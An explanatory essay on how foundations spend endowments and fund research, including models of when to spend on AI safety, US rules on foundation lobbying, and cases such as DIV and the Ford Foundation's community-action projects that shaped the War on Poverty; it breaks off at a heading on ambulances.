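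The Nobel Prizes won by scientists Weaver funded have the same weakness as evidence. The Rockefeller Foundation was the dominant private patron of this kind of biology in the 1930s, so most of the leading researchers would have taken its money at some point, however well or badly it chose. Judging Weaver's choices would require following everyone he supported in, say, 1935, along with similar scientists he rejected. Such a study could start from the foundation's annual reports and archives, but none seems to exist.

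Public funders can tell selective stories too. Kalil recalled that Dan Wattendorf, a programme manager at the defence agency DARPA, paid Moderna to work on infectious disease when it would otherwise have concentrated on cancer. Officials at NIH and other agencies were highly sceptical of Wattendorf's wider plans for fast vaccines and drugs. This use of government money was as bold as anything in Weaver's record, but neither anecdote shows which kind of funder takes more good risks.

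Foundations occasionally acknowledge disappointing results publicly. The Gates Foundation launched its Grand Challenges in Global Health in 2003 to fund inventions such as vaccines that need no refrigeration. By 2014 it had spent about $1 billion on this and related schemes, and Bill Gates admitted that he had been naive about how long the inventions would take to reach poor countries. It is easier for a living donor who doesn't have to fear a board to admit such mistakes than for a programme officer who wants funding for the next year.

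Outsiders cannot easily count the results of a foundation's grants, because American tax returns list the grants but not what came of them. Shekhtman and colleagues tried to link grants to results by searching the acknowledgements in scientific papers, where authors thank their funders. They found 21,472 papers that named a nonprofit funder, but those papers named only 42 of the many thousands of funders that give money to scientific institutions.

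## How fast an endowment should be spent

A foundation that keeps a dollar for later gives up whatever it could do with that dollar today. American private foundations must pay out about 5% a year, but a board can choose to spend faster, and a donor with a donor-advised fund can spend more slowly. The best spending rate depends on how quickly the money grows and how quickly good uses for it disappear.

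### When waiting pays

Suppose a dollar given today does one unit of good. If the foundation invests it instead, it will have 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the return after inflation. Each of those dollars may do less good than before, perhaps because other funders have taken the best projects. Call that yearly fall f. There is also a chance, h, that the foundation loses the money or the opportunity closes. On average, the dollar it held back will do

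(1 + r) × (1 − f) × (1 − h)

units of good. Waiting pays if the result is more than one. When all three numbers are small, that is roughly the same as

r > f + h

A foundation should wait to spend if its investment return is higher than the yearly fall in the value of giving opportunities (f) plus the yearly chance of losing the money or the opportunity. If the value of opportunities rises, for instance because research finds a better treatment, f is negative and the case for waiting is stronger.

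The rule compares one more dollar spent now with one more spent later, so it seldom justifies spending everything at once. In a small field, a foundation might hire the best researchers with its first $10 million and find few others worth hiring with the next $1 billion. Each additional dollar it spends in a year does less good, so at some point it would do better to wait before spending more.

Charities that save children's lives offer a rough way to measure f. Shqipmedia's *Bumi i IA-së në Silicon Valley po ndryshon filantropinë amerikane* (2026), a translation of an article in The Economist, warns that new money from AI fortunes could raise the cost of saving a child's life from about $5,000. A donor who invested at 5% a year for ten years would save more lives than by giving now only if the cost was then below about $8,100.

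### $10 billion at four speeds

A foundation with $10 billion that earns 5% after inflation can give away $500 million a year forever. It can give about $800 million a year if it plans to close after 20 years, or about $1.3 billion if it plans to close after ten. The yearly amount for a plan of n years is

A × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

where A is the starting endowment. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance each year that the opportunity closes, and counts only the grants that the foundation makes before then.

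| Plan | Yearly grants | Total grants | Average total with a 10% yearly chance of closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | $500 million | No limit | $4.5 billion |
| 20 years | $802 million | $16.0 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Ten years | $1.295 billion | $13.0 billion | $7.6 billion |
| All at once | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The slowest plan gives away the most if there is no risk of closure, but that risk reverses the order of the plans. A dollar held for a year grows to $1.05 but has only a 90% chance of being useful, so it is worth about 94.5 cents. After ten years it is worth about 57 cents.

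In the last column, money left over after the opportunity closes counts as worthless. That may be nearly right for a fund with a single purpose, such as preventing a particular catastrophe. A foundation with several purposes could move the money to another of them, so it has less reason to spend quickly.

### Trammell's case for patience

Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, made the best-known case for waiting. 80,000 Hours' 2020 podcast interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 growing by 5% a year to $17 million after 200 years. Trustees would also know more by then about how to use the money.

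Growth alone does not justify waiting, because the cost of doing good might rise just as fast. Trammell's argument also relies on most people's preference for having benefits sooner, which pushes up the return on saving. A philanthropist who cares equally about people alive in 2030 and in 2230 can earn that higher return without sharing the preference.

How fast a foundation should spend also depends on how impatient other funders are. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) modelled funders who support the same public good but discount the future at different rates. Patient funders often did best to invest everything for a long time. If they gave early, impatient funders could give less, so the patient funders' money would partly replace what others would have spent anyway. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) examined the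 same choice between spending and investing when costs, interest rates and discount rates can change over time.

The argument holds only if the donor gives no extra weight to people alive now, returns stay ahead of rising costs, and the fund has a reasonable chance of surviving under trustees who still share its aims. Even then, an American private foundation could not follow the advice fully. If it earned 5% and paid out 5%, it would never grow.

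A patient fund can be a good bet even if it will probably fail. Suppose the $1,000 fund has a 2% chance each year of losing everything. It then has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years, but it would be worth $17 million if it did, so its average value is about $300,000. A donor who follows this reasoning has to accept a more than 98% chance that the fund will leave nothing.

### How patient funds fail

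When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen at 5% interest. He expected each city's fund to reach about £4 million after 200 years, even after spending most of its money at the 100-year mark. In 1990 Boston's fund held roughly $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. Some borrowers had failed to repay, and the apprenticeship system Franklin had in mind had died out.

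Trustees' aims can also change, which is known in this debate as "value drift". Henry Ford II resigned from the board of the Ford Foundation in 1976, complaining that it showed little appreciation of the capitalism that had paid for it. The new aims may have been better than the founders', but a donor who saves money for the distant future is trusting strangers to decide how to spend it.

Governments sometimes take endowments. Henry VIII seized the property of England's monasteries in the 1530s, including land that donors had given for prayer and poor relief. Modern governments are more likely to use taxes. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the tax on the largest foundations' investment income from 1.39% to 10%, but the Senate dropped the increase. A 10% tax would reduce a foundation's 5% annual return to about 4.5%.

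There is also a moral objection to keeping the money invested. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) imagines giving $10 billion to poor people today. They could invest it themselves, and at 7% a year it would grow to about $8.7 trillion in a century. Many would presumably rather spend it on food or a better roof, and a donor who keeps it invested overrides that preference. Supporters of Trammell's view can answer that the people who would benefit in a century have no say either.

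For research, the most important argument for spending early is that grants can compound, as investments do. A researcher trained today can train others, who attract students and money of their own. If this made useful work in a new field grow by 8% a year, the effect of an early grant would be 4.7 times as large after 20 years, while the same money invested at 5% would have grown to only 2.7 times its original value. No field grows like that forever, but outside money may add most in the early years, as it probably did with the Rockefeller Foundation's grants in molecular biology.

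### Models of when to spend on AI safety

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) modeled spending to reduce the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, when its arrival date is uncertain. Their model has a single funder who controls all the money intended for reducing AI risk, which they put at $4 billion. Each year the funder divides its money between safety research, influence over AI developers and governments, and investments.

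In the model, research and influence add up to a level of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, and then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest value of

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

where p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a 2% discount rate for other disasters that would make the work useless.

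The funder's money grows by 20% a year at first, partly because new donors join, and later by 8.5%. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only 23% more progress, and doubling spending on influence produces 15% more. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years. If AGI arrived immediately, the chance of success would be 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

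The table shows the best average annual spending rates for 2022–2030, as a share of the funder's money. The ranges cover the slightly different averages that Cook and Corlouer give for the hard cases.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Real funders were spending 3% at most. The best schedules raised the model's measure of success by between 2% and 39% compared with spending a constant 4%. If safety is hard and AGI is close, the funder has to spend heavily at once to have much chance. If safety is hard but AGI is further away, the funder does better to save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money raises the chance of success fastest.

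The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook, who chose their values, admitted to spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". A month later, Cook ran a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. In that version, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The very high rates in the table therefore depend on the funder being fairly sure that AGI is near. A funder as unsure as Cook would spend at about the American legal minimum, or slightly faster.

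Other modelling choices matter as much. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* describes an earlier model in which the funder spends about 3% a year in the decades around the most likely date for AGI. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports that the best rate stayed below 5% even when AGI was assumed to arrive early. One reason for these low rates is that this funder can do good with money left over after AGI arrives, while leftover money has no value in Cook and Corlouer's model. Cook and Corlouer also built a second model, in which the heaviest spending comes after the most likely year for AGI. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* wondered whether that was a reason to reject the model.

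Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is how it treats other people's research. If universities and AI companies solve the problem, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes the funder cannot delay AGI, which leaves out grants for policies meant to slow it down.

Cook's main model also left out the risk of losing the money, although the later version let its value fall. Cook had estimated the wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, at $32.3 billion. More than half, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The paper came out on 24 October 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Faster spending would not have removed this risk entirely, because FTX's administrators tried to recover some of the grants.

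### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Not everyone thinks short AI timelines are a reason to spend faster. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who invest in AI could multiply their money by 10 to 100. They think donors should spend most of it during the "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems do AI research and improve very quickly. A later episode, *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), discusses using the money to buy AI labour.

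According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks the figure should be 30–50%.

If donors can earn a tenfold return, the danger itself is a weak reason to spend quickly, because even with an 80% chance of losing the money or the opportunity, an invested dollar would be worth two dollars on average. The dispute then depends on how much good a dollar could do later. Manifund points out that other donors who expect an intelligence explosion already own AI investments, so they will get richer too. It expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than AI investments.

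Cook and Corlouer guess that if total spending in a research field grows tenfold, one more dollar does only a fifth as much good as before. A foundation that earned a tenfold return in the meantime would therefore do about twice as much good by waiting as by giving now. If total spending grew 27-fold and the return were still tenfold, waiting would have no advantage.

A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* argued that by then humanity would either have lost or have plenty of funding, with the best opportunities gone. Another thought the real disagreement was about what happens if humanity survives. MacAskill believes that some futures in which humanity survives would be much better than others, so money could still do a lot of good. The tenfold return is also uncertain. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) reports one contributor's guess that the leading AI companies have at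 least a 10% chance of losing about 80% of their value within two years.

### When speed is the advantage

Some people now expect the opportunity to prevent harm from AI to end so soon that investment returns hardly matter. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests there may be an even chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by early 2028 if nobody slows development. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical safety work should therefore aim to produce results within 6 to 12 months. An even chance by early 2028 is a risk of roughly 40% a year. If superintelligence ended the opportunity to prevent harm, a dollar earning 5% would have an expected value of only about 60 cents after a year.

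A 20-year horizon is of little use against a danger that close, but a foundation's independence still matters because its board can decide within days. The foundation can also spend its endowment, while a public agency usually cannot spend its future budgets this year. A foundation with $10 billion could give away $2 billion immediately, four times what it could give every year indefinitely.

In 2020, the privately funded Fast Grants program promised COVID-19 researchers decisions within 48 hours, while an ordinary NIH application usually takes most of a year. The American government also moved quickly that year, committing billions of dollars to COVID-19 vaccines, but by then everyone could see the danger. A foundation's freedom is more valuable before a danger is obvious, when officials would find it hard to justify the spending.

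A foundation that wants to spend quickly still needs people who can find good projects. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion a year soon. That is about $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. A funder that expects to spend heavily in 2028 should therefore be hiring now, even if it keeps most of its money invested.

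Funders who expect AGI later also have reasons to start some projects early. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China. This would be most useful if AGI is far off, but it would take a long time. A funder that waited until it was sure it had 20 years might have only ten left by then.

### Closing dates and endowments without them

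The Gates Foundation has made the largest commitment to spend down, or give away a whole endowment by a set date. Its 2000 charter called for it to close several decades after Bill and Melinda Gates died. By 2013 the plan was to close within 20 years of the deaths of its three trustees, as Beerbohm noted in Boston Review. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the foundation would close much sooner, on 31 December 2045 according to GeekWire, and would spend more than $200 billion by then, twice what it had spent in its first 25 years.

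The plan means spending about $10 billion a year. With a 5% return, the same fortune could support only about $6 billion a year forever. Gates told Fortune that spending sooner "allows us to be very ambitious", and the foundation's goals partly support that argument. If the extra money helps to eradicate polio, every later generation benefits without another grant. Malaria is a harder case, because countries where it survives will still need bed nets and drugs in 2046, and someone else will have to pay for them.

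A foundation that sets a closing date can still make long-term grants. The duty-free magnate Chuck Feeney founded the Atlantic Philanthropies, which gave away about $8 billion and closed in 2020. Some of its last large grants paid for fellowship programmes intended to last about two decades.

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, plan to give away nearly all their wealth within their lifetimes. They are only in their early forties, so this could take decades. If they spread $10 billion evenly over 40 years at a 5% return, they would give about $580 million a year, only slightly more than a perpetual foundation would. Their plan keeps later trustees from changing the aims, but it leaves the speed of spending almost entirely open. So does the pledge by Anthropic's seven co-founders to donate 80% of their wealth, described in IHP's *The new global health philanthropists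 are in a hurry to do good* (2026).

Perpetual endowments suit problems that will still need money in a century and that other funders are likely to keep neglecting. Foundations that have them can also spend faster in an emergency. In 2020 the Ford Foundation sold $1 billion of 30- and 50-year bonds to fund extra grants during the pandemic. It kept its endowment invested, but future boards will have to repay the debt.

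## What it means to do research and development for public policy

Policy R&D means developing and testing a policy, or the knowledge needed for it, so that a government can decide whether to adopt it. A foundation cannot pay for a country's schools or clinics for long, so a better way of teaching or treating people usually lasts only if a government adopts it. The government then takes over the cost and control.

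Companies do little research and development for public policy, partly because so much of the benefit goes to others. Kremer (2023), in *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics*, adds that the only likely customer may be a government that can dictate the price.

### From a problem to a public budget

Suppose a foundation learns that a county jails many people for missing court hearings. Policy R&D on this problem would have six stages:

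1. Find the problem. Researchers interview people who missed hearings and learn that most of them forgot the date.
2. Develop a response. The researchers write a text message for the court to send three days before each hearing.
3. Test it. The court sends the message to half of all defendants, chosen by lottery, and the researchers compare how many in each half turn up.
4. Show that it works at scale. Other counties try it with their own staff and their own out-of-date lists of phone numbers.
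5. Hand it over. The counties pay for the messages from their ordinary budgets and decide what the messages say.
6. Keep measuring. Someone checks every year or two that people haven't started ignoring the messages.

The fourth stage matters because a policy can work well in a trial but less well in general use. A large Tennessee experiment in the late 1980s found that young children learned more in small classes. When California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, it had to hire many teachers who were not fully qualified, and researchers found only small gains.

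Kathryn Oliver, who studies how governments use evidence, told the Associated Press that randomised trials are the best way to compare a policy with the usual treatment, but not the best way to learn whether people find the policy acceptable (Fortune, 2026).

Real policies rarely go through the stages in order. *Foundations and Public Policymaking* (Ferris and Mintrom, 2002) points out that officials may still be defining the problem while they carry out the policy, and that an evaluation may uncover a new problem.

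### Borderline cases

Policy R&D helps officials decide, whereas lobbying tries to get a particular law passed or defeated. The two can overlap when officials ask for advice. *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, guidance from the American tax authority (the IRS), gives an example in which a congressional committee is considering scholarships for study abroad. The committee asks in writing how a foundation with a similar programme selects its students. The foundation explains, and adds its opinion on whether Congress should go ahead. The IRS accepts this because the opinion relates directly to the request, but the same opinion could count as lobbying if nobody had asked.

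Some research on voters comes close to election spending, which tries to change who holds office. Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund Kremer helped start inside the US Agency for International Development (USAID), twice paid for work on report cards that rate politicians for Indian voters. Such a project is research if the cards use the same measures for every party's politicians and the researchers publish whatever they find, but it would be campaigning if the funder chose only districts where one party had a poor record.

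A foundation that runs a free clinic for 20 years is providing charity, and may let the county avoid paying for a clinic of its own. A clinic is harder to classify when its trial has gone well but the county is still deciding whether to fund it. Another year's grant keeps the nurses together while officials find the money. If the foundation is still paying in the fifth such year, with no date set for a decision, it is providing charity rather than doing research and development for public policy.

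Advocacy for a settled conclusion can look much like research. The IRS describes two hypothetical foundations that study pesticides. One collects evidence of the dangers and supports bills to ban pesticides, without giving readers enough facts to judge for themselves. The other sets out the advantages and disadvantages of using pesticides, restricting them and replacing them, and concludes that legislators should act promptly. The IRS treats only the second project as nonpartisan analysis. To count as policy R&D, that project would also need a funder willing to publish the opposite conclusion, and outsiders can rarely check whether a funder is willing to do that.

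### Signs that philanthropy is playing this role

A foundation is doing policy R&D if it tests a policy in a way that could show the foundation was wrong, the government is free to refuse the policy, and public money pays for it afterwards. Researchers can make the test more credible by announcing in advance what they will measure and publishing the result either way.

A government's freedom to refuse a policy is a matter of degree. A county that is short of money may accept a policy it doubts because a large grant comes with it. The grant may also pay the salaries of the officials who decide whether to continue the policy. The clearest evidence that a government chose a policy freely is that it keeps paying for it after the grant ends, when it could spend the money on something else.

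Not every project needs to lead to public funding, because a trial showing that a popular policy doesn't work can save the government a lot of money. A foundation should expect governments to refuse some of what it offers. If governments adopt every pilot, the foundation may be testing only safe ideas, or the governments may feel unable to refuse.

Ferris and Mintrom doubt that analyses and pilots have much effect by themselves. They suggest that foundations seeking to shape policy build networks and cultivate relationships with policymakers. This is probably good advice for getting a policy adopted, but it makes adoption weaker evidence that the policy was good.

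### What American law allows

Congress began taxing foundations' lobbying in 1969, in the same law that introduced the minimum payout. A private foundation that lobbies owes 20% of what it spent on lobbying, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending owes 5%, up to $10,000, according to Family Foundation Advisor (2016). If the foundation does not correct the mistake in time, it owes another 100%. The law also taxes spending to influence elections, including most voter registration drives, as Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations* explains.

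Tax law defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation. The ban on lobbying therefore does not cover attempts to influence executive, administrative or judicial decisions, according to the law firm Adler & Colvin. For example, a foundation can urge a health department to change its vaccination schedule. Paul Brest, Larry Kramer's predecessor at the Hewlett Foundation, noted in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* that foundations can also pay for lawsuits intended to change policy. A foundation can do either after it has already decided which policy it wants, so policy work that the law allows is not always policy R&D.

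Foundations can also discuss legislation in some circumstances. They may publish nonpartisan analysis, even if it supports one side, as long as it gives a full and fair account of the facts. They may give technical advice when a legislature, committee or agency asks in writing. The request must come from the whole body, so a private request from a single senator is not enough. The body must also make the answer available to all its members. Foundations may also discuss broad social problems and defend their own legal powers.

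Messages about ballot measures are riskier for foundations because the voters are acting as legislators. Alliance for Justice's *Parks v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* describes a case in which a court decided that most of a foundation's messages about ballot measures were lobbying, even though some did not name a measure or tell people how to vote.

Other organisations have more freedom:

| Vehicle | Lobbying | Elections for public office | Tax deduction for donors |
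|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Taxed, with exceptions | May not back candidates | Yes |
| Public charity | Limited amount | May not back candidates | Yes |
| Advocacy group, or "501(c)(4)" | No limit if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed if not its main activity | No |
| Philanthropic LLC | No limit | Allowed under campaign finance law | No |

A public charity can choose a formula that lets it spend up to 20% of its first $500,000 in spending on lobbying and a smaller share of the rest, with a total cap of $1 million a year. A foundation can support such a charity as long as the grant is not earmarked for lobbying. For example, if a charity plans a $300,000 project that includes $50,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give it up to $250,000. A rich donor can also fund research through a foundation and lobby on the same subject through an LLC or advocacy group, because the tax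 rules restrict only the use of tax-deductible money.

### Bernholz's objection

The idea that foundations serve as government's R&D department long predates today's large donors. Lucy Bernholz, who studies philanthropy, called it a myth in 2006 and traced it to a few programmes from about 1961 to 1966. The Rockefeller Foundation supported A Better Chance, which helped disadvantaged pupils get into good schools, and the federal government took up the idea in Upward Bound. Ford Foundation projects influenced President Johnson's War on Poverty. Close friendships between foundation staff and officials in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations helped these programmes influence policy.

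Bernholz thought foundations had wrongly concluded from these years that "foundations pilot and the government replicates", and that public money will keep a successful pilot going. She was also sceptical of the newer hope that markets would take over what foundations began.

Carnegie's libraries and the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research in Mexico are examples from other periods. But Bernholz complained that foundations treat a few cases as the normal result, and few researchers have followed a whole set of pilots to see how many of them governments kept.

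### What American cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. City departments ran them between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies psychology to public services. Much of this work was part of What Works Cities, an initiative funded by Bloomberg Philanthropies, so it is close to the kind of R&D that Bernholz doubted. Each trial tested a "nudge", such as a simpler letter asking people to pay an overdue bill. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points on average, from about 15%.

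From 2021 the researchers contacted every department to ask whether it had used the new wording since the trial. Departments had used it after 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. This rate is low given that the letters were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and managers had approved them before the trials began.

The strength of the evidence made little difference to adoption overall. Adoption depended on whether the city already sent that kind of letter or email before the trial. The table shows how many trials led to adoption, separating those with a clear benefit (positive and statistically significant) from the rest.

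| | Clear benefit | No clear benefit | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| City already sent something similar | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| New letter or email | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| All | 10 of 33 | 10 of 40 | 20 of 73 (27%) |

When a city already sent a yearly reminder, someone had the job of sending it and could easily paste in better wording. When a trial had introduced the reminder, nobody had that job afterwards, and in 46 of 52 cases the city sent nothing. The gap in adoption between the two kinds of reminder was 55 percentage points. Postage does not explain the gap, which was as wide for emails and texts and persisted when the researchers compared trials within the same city. The researchers had asked 118 academics, officials and other forecasters to predict the results, and the forecasters expected a gap of 11 points.

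The researchers estimate that the cities gained only a third of what they could have if they had adopted every nudge that worked. In a follow-up survey, 62 city employees said the most useful help would be for senior officials to make adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence the least useful of seven options.

The numbers are small, and the choice between existing and new letters was not random, so other differences may account for part of the gap. The count also does not include what cities learned more broadly. After 22% of the trials, cities reported using similar nudges elsewhere or running more experiments.

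Even so, the results complicate Reich's discovery argument, which holds that foundations are valuable because they try what governments would not. These cities were good at improving what they already did but bad at continuing anything new. A foundation with a new idea may therefore need to plan early for who will run it and pay for staff to set it up inside the government, rather than assume a good result will be enough.

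### What Brazilian mayors did with research

City officials in the American study already knew their results. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested what happens when politicians learn about research done elsewhere. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors in Brazil, they invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. A presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payments and handed out a short summary.

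About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later and reached someone in 81% of them. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group used tax reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error running from roughly zero to 21 points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, the invitation raised use by only about four points.

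Mayors who could not run again were about as likely to attend and to adopt the letters as those who could. This suggests that re-election was not their only motive, though the study was too small to rule out moderate differences. In a separate experiment, 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, were willing on average to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the results of a study of early childhood programmes. They gave more weight to larger studies, but about a quarter did not change their minds at all.

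The Brazilian result is encouraging for funders who summarise and spread research, which costs far less than running new trials. But tax letters are an easy policy to adopt, because they are cheap, uncontroversial and bring in money. Some mayors may just have needed to learn that the letters existed, and a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that the session had more effect in places that already sent letters, although another explanation fitted the data about as well.

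### How a few successes paid for DIV

DIV took ideas in any sector from companies, charities or academics. It gave up to $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a rigorous test, and up to $15 million to expand something that worked. Kremer and three colleagues followed its early portfolio of 41 innovations, funded between 2010 and 2012.

Nine of the 41 innovations reached more than a million people, according to the Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)*. Five of the nine had data good enough to estimate the value of their benefits. One of these put stickers in Kenyan minibuses encouraging passengers to complain about dangerous driving. DIV spent $207,000 on the stickers. Road accidents fell by 25% in a trial, and the stickers were eventually used in more than 40,000 minibuses.

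The researchers credited DIV with a share of each innovation's benefits equal to its share of the money invested in developing it. DIV's share of the benefits from the five innovations came to $281 million by 2019, while its whole portfolio cost $16 million. Even if the other 36 innovations achieved nothing, each dollar produced about $17 in benefits. Innovations were more likely to spread if they cost little per person, had earlier evidence behind them, involved academic researchers, or used an existing distribution network. Those that used an existing network were three times as likely to be widely adopted, though they may also have been cheaper.

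Kremer, who is DIV's scientific director and helped to develop some of the innovations, acknowledges that this method does not show what would have happened without DIV. But the portfolio would have covered its costs even if 94% of the benefits credited to it would have happened anyway.

The results give less evidence about hand-over to governments, because a product could reach a million people through a company or charity without any government paying for it. Some projects did involve a government. For example, Teaching at the Right Level groups children by what they can already read or calculate instead of by age. DIV partly supported the research on it in India and later helped the Zambian government introduce it.

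### After USAID closed

By October 2024 DIV had made 327 grants worth $260 million, according to USAID (2024). Devex reported that its budget was about $40 million a year, compared with nearly $30 billion for USAID. DIV therefore needed other parts of the agency to expand its best projects, but they often didn't. Coefficient Giving gave DIV $45 million while DIV was still part of the government, and supported an effort to spread its most promising projects across USAID.

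The Trump administration ended DIV with a stop-work order in early 2025, before dismantling the rest of USAID. Open Road, a lender to charities, raised $14 million for loans to cover funding gaps, starting with DIV's grantees. It expected most of the loans to become gifts because the government might never pay what it owed, according to ImpactAlpha's *Open Road raises $14 million to bridge funding gaps*. Applications to a similar public fund that France set up in 2021 rose by 80% in 2025, according to Devex's *The DIV Fund*.

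In February 2026 former DIV leaders launched the DIV Fund, an independent charity, with $48 million from Coefficient Giving and an anonymous donor. It hopes to give away $25 million a year, a little more than half of DIV's old budget. Kremer, its scientific director, told the Associated Press that private money was "only filling part of the gap".

Private donors have taken over an R&D programme that a government started, which reverses the usual hand-over. The new fund can choose projects without worrying about Congress, but it is no longer part of a large aid agency. It plans to persuade the World Bank and other governments to adopt its recommendations. Kremer says the programmes it supports usually end up with local government funding or their own revenue, so they depend less on foreign aid.

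According to the Center for Global Development, the fund has since opened its first call for applications, and a bill in Congress suggests some interest in creating a similar fund inside the government again. Of the original $48 million, $20 million went to DIV's former grantees. The remaining $28 million would last little more than a year at the planned spending rate, so the fund will soon need more money from its donors or from a government.

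## Foundation programmes that governments adopted, and some they did not

Most of the American city trials tested the wording of a letter, and city departments kept about a quarter of what they tried. Foundations have also contributed to much larger policies, including President Johnson's War on Poverty, America's ambulance services, new rules for judging teachers, and the dismantling of Soviet nuclear weapons. These four cases show how an idea gets from a foundation into law, and how little anyone may know by then about whether it works. Because they are famous cases, they are no guide to how often governments adopt foundations' ideas.

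### Community action in six cities, then 600

In the early 1960s the Ford Foundation was by far the richest foundation in the United States. Paul Ylvisaker, who ran its public affairs department, was worried about the run-down inner-city districts that he called "gray areas". Earlier immigrants had used such neighbourhoods as a first step up, but Ylvisaker thought this no longer worked for the Black and white families arriving from the rural South, or for Puerto Ricans.

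He took his theory from Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, researchers at Columbia University, who argued that young people joined gangs because poverty and racial barriers had closed off legitimate ways to succeed. If so, treating delinquents one at a time would fail, and a city would have to change its schools, welfare offices and job services together. Ford paid for new local organisations to attempt this in about half a dozen places. The organisations, whose boards included elected officials and residents, planned services across agencies and applied for federal grants. By late 1962 Ford and the federal government had allocated some $30 million to the projects, according to the historian James Allen Smith's *Foundations and Public Policymaking: A Historical Perspective* (2002).

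The projects made poor experiments because managers needed to change their programmes as they went along, and they resisted researchers who wanted them to keep to one version long enough to measure it. City agencies fought over who controlled what, and racial conflict split the organisations in New Haven and Philadelphia. A study that Ford had paid for described the programme as a "grandiose fusion of paternalism and bureaucracy".

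The federal government adopted Ford's approach before it knew how these problems would turn out, and before researchers had finished evaluating any of the projects. A few days after President Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, his chief economic adviser, Walter Heller, told Lyndon Johnson that he had been thinking about ways to fight poverty. Johnson told him to go ahead at full speed. Heller needed a programme quickly, and he took the idea of community action from the Ford projects. Congress passed the Economic Opportunity Act in 1964, and the federal government set out to do in 600 cities what Ford had tried in about six.

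The Act called for the "maximum feasible participation" of poor residents. Many mayors soon faced federally funded opponents, and in 1967 Congress allowed local governments to take control of the agencies. The official poverty rate fell from 19% in 1964 to about 12% in 1969, but the economy was booming and Social Security benefits were rising, so it is hard to say what community action contributed. About 1,000 community action agencies still operate, as does Head Start, the federal preschool programme that began as one of their activities.

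A federal campaign against poverty would probably have happened without Ford. Michael Harrington's book *The Other America* had drawn attention to poverty, and Kennedy had set up a task force on it in June 1963. Ford had more influence on the campaign's form. The Labor Department wanted a jobs programme, and more of the money might have gone to that without community action. But Ford shares the credit for this influence, because a presidential committee on juvenile delinquency was already paying for similar projects based on the same theory.

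Many people at Ford counted the 1964 Act among the foundation's greatest successes. But Ford's closeness to politics also provoked anger. In 1967 it paid for a voter registration drive in Cleveland, and politicians in both parties believed the drive gave Carl Stokes, the city's first Black mayor, his winning margin. The anger over this and other grants, along with financial scandals at smaller foundations, led to the 1969 limits on foundations' political activity.

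### Ambulances and 911

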